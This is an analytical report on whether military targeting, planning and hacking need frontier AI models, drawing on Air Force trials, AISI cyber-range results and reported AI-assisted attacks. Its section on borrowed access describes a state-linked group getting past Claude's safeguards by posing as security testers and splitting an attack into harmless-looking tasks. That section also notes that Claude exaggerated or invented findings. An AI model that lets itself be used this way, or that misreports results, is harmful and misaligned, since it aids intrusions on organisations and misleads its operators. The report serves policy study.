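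Later accounts put more weight on decisions by senior officers and on the software. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) both relayed Bloomberg's report. Their headlines overstate AI's role, since both articles describe it as one of several contributing causes.

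The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date but differ on whether Maven made people less likely to check it. Maven could have had that effect even if it worked exactly as intended. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed them up.

A more capable model with access to the analyst's note might have caught the error, but so might much simpler tools. A link between two databases could have brought up the note, and a narrow vision model could have compared old and new satellite images. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

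### Older methods in Israel and Ukraine

Israel had automated much of its targeting before today's language models existed. A system called Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Both seem to rely mainly on older machine learning, which looks for patterns in data such as phone records. The former Israeli military chief Aviv Kochavi said that in the 2021 Gaza war a machine produced 100 new targets a day, half of which were attacked. He said the army had once produced about 50 a year.

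In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, and that the army knew roughly one in ten was a mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine is right, Israel used a system with a serious error rate because its commanders accepted the errors. How capable targeting software has to be depends on how many wrongful deaths a force will tolerate, and a desperate government may tolerate many.

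Ukraine's Delta is closer to the map at the centre of Maven. It puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one screen, which mostly takes ordinary software and good organisation. Avengers, a vision system that works with Delta, searches video for Russian equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry has said Avengers finds about 12,000 items a week. That number must include many repeat sightings, since several cameras may film the same tank in a day. Both systems have been useful to a country much poorer than the United States, and neither depended on a frontier model for its basic work.

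### Trials of AI-drafted plans

Planning tests the case for frontier models better than spotting vehicles does. The US Air Force has run several trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams from companies and the Air Force had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work. Officers then tried the tools in simulated fighting.

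In the first trial, in 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then through a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the tools made decisions seven times as fast and tripled the number of valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. The staff always used AI second, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Later trials gave these results:

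| Trial | Task | People alone | AI tools, or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under 1 minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify targets, match weapons and draft plans | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time |

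Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools in DASH-2 were about 400 times as fast as people. Some of the tools' options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general on the project gives the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky is cloudy, the kind of mistake that is harder to notice than an absurd one. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favorable and puts accuracy on a par with human performance. It also mentions a case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and adds that changing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

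Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. An officer who needed one minute to check each solution would take five hours to check those for a single problem. Past a certain point, a tool that produces three good options would be more useful than one that produces 300 of mixed quality. More capable models could help if they make fewer subtle mistakes or can find those that other software makes.

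The DASH-3 result, 97 percent against 48, comes from an Air Force public affairs article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives several reasons not to treat this as a clear win for AI. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the data so that its software could read it. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out, and Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for real use. The published results also leave out how the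 weaker tools performed.

The 2026 MASH trial came closer to real staff work by linking tools from different companies, with each tool's output becoming the next one's input. The figure of five or six assignments in the time of one comes from a single captain's account in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

These trials do not show whether planning needs a frontier model, because the Air Force did not name the companies or their models. Ohlund's warnings about language models that do not know military jargon suggest that at least some of the tools used language models. Because the trials were unclassified, teams could have connected to a frontier model over the internet. But ordinary optimisation software has for decades handled problems like matching weapons to targets by range, fuel and timing. The Air Force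 could test whether a frontier model is needed by giving one team a frontier model and another a small open-weight model, with the same data and the same two weeks.

### General models or military ones?

An experiment at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, gives some support to Szewczyk's case for using frontier models in planning. Faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same oral exam that students take, and no examiner failed any of them. General models evidently know a lot about strategy without special military training. But because every model passed, the exam doesn't show how much the best one adds, and discussing a campaign is easier than working out where each tanker aircraft must be and when.

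Several start-ups say that this second kind of work is beyond general models. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine and co-founder of Smack Technologies, said in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that models like Claude could not do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large strike requires. "There is no training set for World War Three," he said, so a company needs people with military experience to teach its models. Smack had just raised $32 million to build such models. Jason Rathje of webAI, another company in the field, said that military organisations often need systems tuned for particular tasks and control over the model, the data and the computers.

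These people have products to sell, but independent writers have made similar points. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, a commentary published by the War College, found that a planning tool called Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that armed forces don't need the latest model and should care more about good data and getting a good-enough model into use. They write that smaller models trained on better data often match or beat frontier models in a specialised field. Goldman works at the National Security Agency and Grossman at the University of Chicago, so neither has an obvious reason to understate what large models can do.

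Markoff's objection may already be out of date, because a current frontier model can write a program to do the geometry, or pass the problem to planning software and explain the answer. A smaller model can do this too, though it will probably make more mistakes on unusual problems. The start-ups' best argument is that even a frontier model trained on the internet will lack the facts that matter if they are classified or exist only in officers' memories. Some of the start-ups plan to adapt open-weight models to military data rather than train large models of their own.

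By 2024, Chinese researchers with military ties had built ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions, on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. No public evidence shows that a headquarters has relied on it. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* cites reports that China has used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in military hospitals and training programmes, where mistakes do less harm than in combat.

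### What the Pentagon fought over

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the American military valued freedom in how it used Claude more than continued access to it. When the two sides renegotiated a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the declaration in court.

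The Pentagon was evidently willing to give up Claude, the model it knew best, rather than accept a supplier's conditions, so control seems to have mattered more to it than any advantage Claude had over its rivals. Undersecretary Emil Michael described a "whoa moment" when leaders realised how much they depended on one company that might cut off access in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon also worried that the models might not follow instructions, according to Defense One.

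The Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok, rather than turning to small models. It apparently still wanted frontier AI, but from suppliers that would not set the same conditions. By June Grok was running in Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes Stanley's sworn statement that Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model". The government was then defending the data centre behind Grok against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, so it had a strong reason to make the model sound irreplaceable. Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* reports that in the same case the government called Grok one of only four models that could support national security work. If there are four, the Pentagon could probably do without any one of them.

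Replacing Claude took time, however. Michael said he could not easily turn on another model, because classified systems take a lot of work to connect. The first public confirmation that Grok was working in Maven came more than three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk.

A belligerent that rented its language model from abroad could lose it overnight, and it might not have three months to spare. It would still have its maps, connected databases and vision models. If the NGA official's figures are right, an American headquarters in that position would drop from 5,000 targets a day to 1,000. A weaker state would have fewer aircraft and missiles to supply with targets, so losing the model might barely affect its strikes, though its staff would work longer hours.

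## Controlled tests of AI hacking

Hacking is easier to test than battle planning, because an attacker either gains control of a computer or doesn't, whereas officers can disagree about whether a plan would work. Researchers can also give several AI models the same target and budget, and nobody has published a comparison like that for drones in combat or for Maven. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI hacking this way since 2023, and its results are probably the best public evidence on whether hacking needs a frontier model.

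### How a cyber range works

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. But the challenges test particular skills in isolation, while a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines.

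A cyber range tests the whole sequence. Engineers build a network of simulated computers, give the model a starting point and an objective, and let it work without help. The model types a command, reads the computer's response and chooses what to try next. It continues until it reaches the objective or uses up its budget, which testers count in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A model uses much of its budget rereading its own earlier work, so 100 million tokens is less than it sounds.

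If the engineers planned a route through the range's network, they can divide the route into steps and measure how far each model gets. A model solves the range only if it reaches the end. If the range has no planned route, testers can check whether the model achieved the objective.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. That paper compared seven models at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

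The best single run in that comparison reached 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 expert hours. The last ten steps held more than half the work, so a step count can make a model look closer to a complete attack than it is.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the range. With 100 million tokens per run from AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 had the same token budget but averaged 16 steps and never solved the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the 3 in 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few runs, the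 difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to what a wartime attacker might target, because it simulates an industrial control system of the kind that runs power stations and waterworks. The most recent models in the earlier paper completed fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers and never reached the industrial part. The newer version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

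Neither network had anyone defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that by spring 2026 the best models could take over a small, poorly protected network once they were inside. They provide little evidence about well-defended networks, so AISI built a harder test.

### Zero Energy

"Zero Energy" simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The engineers did not deliberately leave a way in. The purpose was to see whether a model could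 find and use an attack path by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

A model solved Zero Energy by obtaining a secret that gives administrative control of the research section. AISI told the models the objective and nothing about how to reach it. These were the results, published on 1 December 2026:

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
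|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 74 percent, though it may not always succeed.

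*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is no more than the cost of the cheapest guidance module on a Ukrainian attack drone. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

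Zorz quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Models had not done this on AISI's earlier ranges.

### A threshold inside the frontier

GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model when it came out, only months before the Astra models, but it failed on every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. The capability threshold for this task therefore lay between two frontier models from the same company. Among drone detectors, by contrast, a model nearly eight times larger than another scored only about a point higher on photographs of open roads.

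*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, also found a sharp increase in capability. GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller on isolated tasks. It scored 100 percent to Sol's 94 percent on simulated network attacks, and 100 percent to Sol's 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws.

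A long attack, like a strike on a vehicle, can fail if any one step fails, so small differences in reliability have large effects. If a model gets only one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds at each 94 percent of the time, it will complete the attack about 14 percent of the time. With a 99 percent success rate at each step, it will complete the attack about 72 percent of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so this is only an illustration of how a modest gain in skill could make a model that usually fails succeed most of the time.

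OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It defines "Critical" partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI considered its results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

Some of the gap may be due to model size rather than age, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in both an Astra and a Sol version, and the two names may mark different sizes. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. But a hacking unit that could use only GPT-5.6 Sol would still have failed to take control of this network.

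Trailing the frontier is also a serious disadvantage on narrower tasks. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model a year behind the leader could handle tasks only about a sixth as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI could barely measure them with its longest tasks.

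### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse many hacking requests. The results are therefore closer to what a government could do with special access from the developer, or what anyone could do with an equally capable open-weight model, than to what an ordinary customer could do. Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

No security team was watching the network either, so no person or AI investigated the alerts from its automated protection or shut the intruder out. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert defender plenty of time to do both. Irregular found that the two generations were almost equally good at evasion, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. This may be the most important result for a military attacker, because armed forces usually have people watching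 their most valuable networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests should include active defenders.

A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly on simulated computers, and the systems had no updates from September 2026 or later.

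Other omissions could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, no real employees and no forgotten old machines. Cloud services might have stopped the models, but attackers often get in through careless employees and old machines. AISI also thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

All three models faced the same range, so its flaws can't easily explain why two succeeded and one failed. But those flaws make it uncertain whether either Astra model would succeed against a military network with competent defenders on duty. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on what it called fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently covers very different defences.

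### How far extra computation can go

A weaker model can try to make up for its lack of skill by working longer. In an earlier paper, AISI found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of completed steps on The Last Ones. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special expertise from the person running the model.

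That increase raised Opus 4.6's average by about six steps, from 9.8 to 16. If the pattern continued, a billion tokens would raise it to about 22, the same as the first Mythos Preview's average with 100 million. At the price per token of the median Zero Energy run, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, which any government could afford. The delay might matter more, because at the speed of that run the attack would take almost nine days.

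This pattern may not continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, looked at five models on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released only five months before Opus 4.6, had stopped improving, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, in which case more tokens would only lead to more failed attempts.

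Stronger models can also use more tokens, and they tend to make better use of the extra ones. McFadyen and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges. Newer models solved more of the challenges at least twice, especially the hard ones, and solved them more reliably. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that models solved about 8 percent of its narrow hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A test with a small budget may therefore understate the lead of frontier models.

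Repetition helps a model that succeeds occasionally. If each run has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent runs have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a test range, failed runs cost only money, but on a real network any of them might alert the defenders, who could then close the route for good. Repetition doesn't help a model that has no chance of success, as may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

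Extra computation therefore substitutes fairly well for a slightly better model but poorly for a much better one. A belligerent whose AI is a few months behind could probably use more computation to catch up when attacking weakly defended networks, but perhaps not when attacking strongly defended ones.

### Could small models do what Mythos did?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it, citing the model's offensive capabilities. It presented as evidence serious flaws that Mythos had found in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Within weeks, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported two studies suggesting that small, openly available models could reproduce most of Mythos's analyses. If they can, withholding Mythos would do little to stop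 a hostile state from finding the same kind of flaw.

The best-known study was AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The company tested eight models on a flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, another operating system, and all eight detected it. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. A slightly larger open model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

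But the models had a lot of help. AISLE had isolated the relevant code for them. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they also received a description of the flaw to look for, along with hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, tested how much such help matters by changing what the models saw:

| What the models received | Result |
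|---|---|
| The whole file, as in Anthropic's account of Mythos | No model found the flaw |
| Only the function containing the flaw | Some came closer, but none found it reliably |
| A precise description of how the flaw works | Models can find it reliably |

Semgrep put AISLE's test in the last row. On this evidence, small models can recognise a flaw when someone describes it to them, but they can't find flaws that nobody knew about, the ability that made Mythos remarkable.

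False alarms are another problem. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE's models caught the real flaw in 18 of 18 checks but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. At that rate, scanning a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw would produce more than 6,600 false alarms. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need over a year and a half of full-time work to check them all. Eighteen checks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a much lower rate would make the real flaw hard to find among the false alarms.

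Software can supply some of the missing help. A program can cut a large codebase into pieces, show each to a small model and use further checks to discard false alarms. AISLE later described a simple pipeline that reproduced one Mythos result without anyone pointing it to the right code, but it was less successful at reproducing AISLE's own results. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley puts the company ahead of every frontier laboratory in three of eight categories of discovered flaws. That achievement belongs to a whole system and the experts who built it. A losing state would need both, and experts are harder to get than a downloadable model.

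Other evidence suggests Mythos made a practical difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Some of the rise may have come from other AI tools and from people looking harder. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw.

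Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The forum essay compares an exploit, the code that uses a flaw, to a lockpick made for a particular lock. The main tests of small models covered detection and analysis, whereas Mythos had built working exploits and taken over a whole simulated network. So AISLE's result doesn't show that a small model could have solved The Last Ones, let alone Zero Energy.

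AISLE's result may matter more for flaws that are already public. A security update reveals which code changed and often what was wrong with it, which is much the same help that AISLE's models received. Small models may therefore be good enough to help attack organisations that are slow to install updates. A country under bombardment may have many such organisations, because its power companies and railways can't easily shut down their computers for maintenance.

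## Reported AI-assisted cyberattacks and the record of cyber operations in war

Real attackers can look for easy targets, and many networks are much weaker than the ones AISI builds. In the autumn of 2026, authorities in Britain, the United States and Japan reported a surge in break-ins, many of which involved AI. When investigators could identify the models used, most were cheap.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

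Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let a language model run one hacking tool after another with little human help. Developers intended these frameworks for testing an organisation's defences with its permission. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

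The attacks exploited only old weaknesses. The frameworks gave attackers speed, thoroughness and low costs rather than new abilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. They also made so many attempts that defenders could easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released for free in August. It works with any language model, including Claude and GPT. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI found attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI explained that these models are fairly capable, cheap and willing to help with anything the user describes as a security test. That willingness makes the attackers' choice weaker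 evidence about how capable a model they needed, because some may have picked DeepSeek only after Claude refused, and would have used a frontier model without safeguards if they could.

Attackers did real harm with cheap models. Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's alert, describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. It also describes a break-in at a backup service, after which the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft linked that operation to the Chinese state, so governments use this software as well as criminals. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) relays a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker gave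 an AI agent only rudimentary instructions and it found a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

On 5 December the FBI added that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title is not evidence of unusually capable models. In the attacks it describes, intruders chain together several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control.

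XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, found in August 2026 that mid-priced and open-weight models had become useful for hacking. Six months earlier, they had lost track of moderately complex tasks. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), XBOW's head of AI said that users could afford to run a cheap model for longer, and that the extra time sometimes let it outperform a frontier model.

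The surge came months after the first frontier model solved one of AISI's ranges in April, but soon after ARTEX became available. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued security updates at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. The timing suggests that a good-enough model with free software around it increased attacks more than a better model that few people could use. This is only an inference from dates, and Forlini (2026) cited experts in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* who attributed the surge to the models themselves. Both views could be right, because a new and powerful model can still be well behind the frontier.

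Japan's figures show the sharpest rise. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches, but a count of reports cannot establish that. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports. A Reuters survey of 16 security companies found a smaller increase, of 30 to 100 percent in a year. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) notes that not all the companies agreed. The companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they have some interest in emphasising the threat.

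### Frontier models on borrowed access

Attackers can use a frontier model without owning one. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a handful of confirmed break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

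The group mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, and Claude mainly ran them and interpreted the results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. A weaker model would presumably have wasted more of their time. If XBOW is right about how badly cheap models did in early 2026, this campaign probably needed a frontier model when it took place. A year later, a cheap model with a good framework could perhaps do much of the same work.

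Attackers who rely on someone else's AI model can lose access suddenly. Anthropic could see how the group was using Claude, and it banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days. But the group had broken in before the bans, and a few weeks of access may be enough for spying.

Others have used stolen keys to get access to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes several of them, including one in which a lone activist used stolen access keys to attack European political parties. Amazon found groups that used stolen keys to pay for AI, which they then used to look for more keys. To keep a frontier model away from a hostile state, the developer must therefore guard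 the model and every customer must protect its keys.

Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. If that is true, some people who thought they were using a cheap model were getting answers from a frontier one, and records of which models attackers chose may overstate what cheap models can do. The rerouting would not affect anyone who ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

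### Why incidents and tests give different answers

A model that had been at the frontier only months earlier failed every time on AISI's hardest range, yet cheap models broke into many real organisations. Much of the difference comes from how attackers choose their targets. Suppose a cheap agent can break into 2 percent of organisations. A criminal gang that tries 1,000 of them will get into about 20, and it may not care which. An army that needs to break into one particular air-defence network has at best a 2 percent chance, and probably less, because that network is likely to be better protected than most. An attacker who will take any victim therefore needs little capability, but one who needs a specific, well-defended target may need a frontier model.

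An attacker with a frontier model will also use an old weakness if one is available. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Simple methods in an incident report therefore don't show that the attacker used a weaker model.

Reports also omit attacks that nobody notices. If attackers make 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders notice 80 percent of the noisy ones but only 10 percent of the quiet ones, the defenders will report 90 intrusions, 80 of them noisy. If better models make quieter intrusions, incident records will therefore make cheap models look more important than they are. This bias may be small for now, because Irregular found in tests that newer models were hardly better at evasion. Anthropic's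 records have a different bias because the company can see only what people do with Claude, so they leave out attacks that use other models, such as DeepSeek.

The NCSC takes both kinds of evidence seriously. A week after describing attacks that exploited old weaknesses, it responded to AISI's latest range results with a second warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

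Defenders can use frontier models too, which should raise the threshold for attackers. This may happen slowly because, according to David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails, whereas a defending agent works on live systems. A bad security update there can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step. American banks, airports and email services suffered a series of outages in November 2026. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) says no evidence has linked them to ARTEX, and Johnson writes that widespread installation of security updates for flaws found by AI seems to have caused some of them.

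### Has hacking changed wars?

Even a successful hack may make little difference to a war. The political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov published the first statistical study of the question, *Invisible Digital Front*, in 2019. They collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks and more than 26,000 military operations from the early years of the conflict in eastern Ukraine, along with a smaller set of events from Syria's civil war. They tested whether hacking by one side helped predict fighting over the following days, after accounting for the tendency of violence to follow earlier violence.

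They found little or no effect in either war. When one side's soldiers attacked, the other side's soldiers tended to respond, but hacking produced no such response. Hackers also had trouble reacting to events at the front, let alone shaping them.

Most of the attacks in the study were minor, such as knocking websites offline. Kostyuk and Zhukov could count only attacks that became public, so their data would not include a spy who quietly read an enemy's messages. Such spying can help in battle, as Turkey's hacking of Syrian soldiers' phones in 2020 did for a time. The study is good evidence that harassment by hackers did not move the front, but weak evidence about espionage.

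In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, set out a theory of why even serious attacks disappoint. Hackers have to turn an enemy's own systems against it without being discovered, which forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control. If they hurry, they have less time to learn how the system works, so the effect is likely to be weaker or harder to control. A larger effect usually takes more time and carries a greater risk of discovery or unintended damage.

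Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Hackers prepared for about 19 months before they cut off electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015. About 225,000 customers lost power, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian hackers released in June 2017, was far more intense. It also escaped their control and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Maschmeyer found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five operations. The theory fits these cases well, but five cases from one conflict cannot prove that it holds generally.

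The attack on the American satellite company Viasat looks like the best case for hacking as a weapon of war. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used one of Viasat's satellites. Ukraine's military was a customer. By Viasat's account, the hackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access system, so even a militarily important attack could start with an ordinary mistake.

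The attack was very well timed but poorly controlled, and it also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Its effect on the fighting is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but said months later that the army had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite as a backup. Starlink terminals began arriving within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. The hack may have helped Russian troops in the first hours, but it did not change the campaign.

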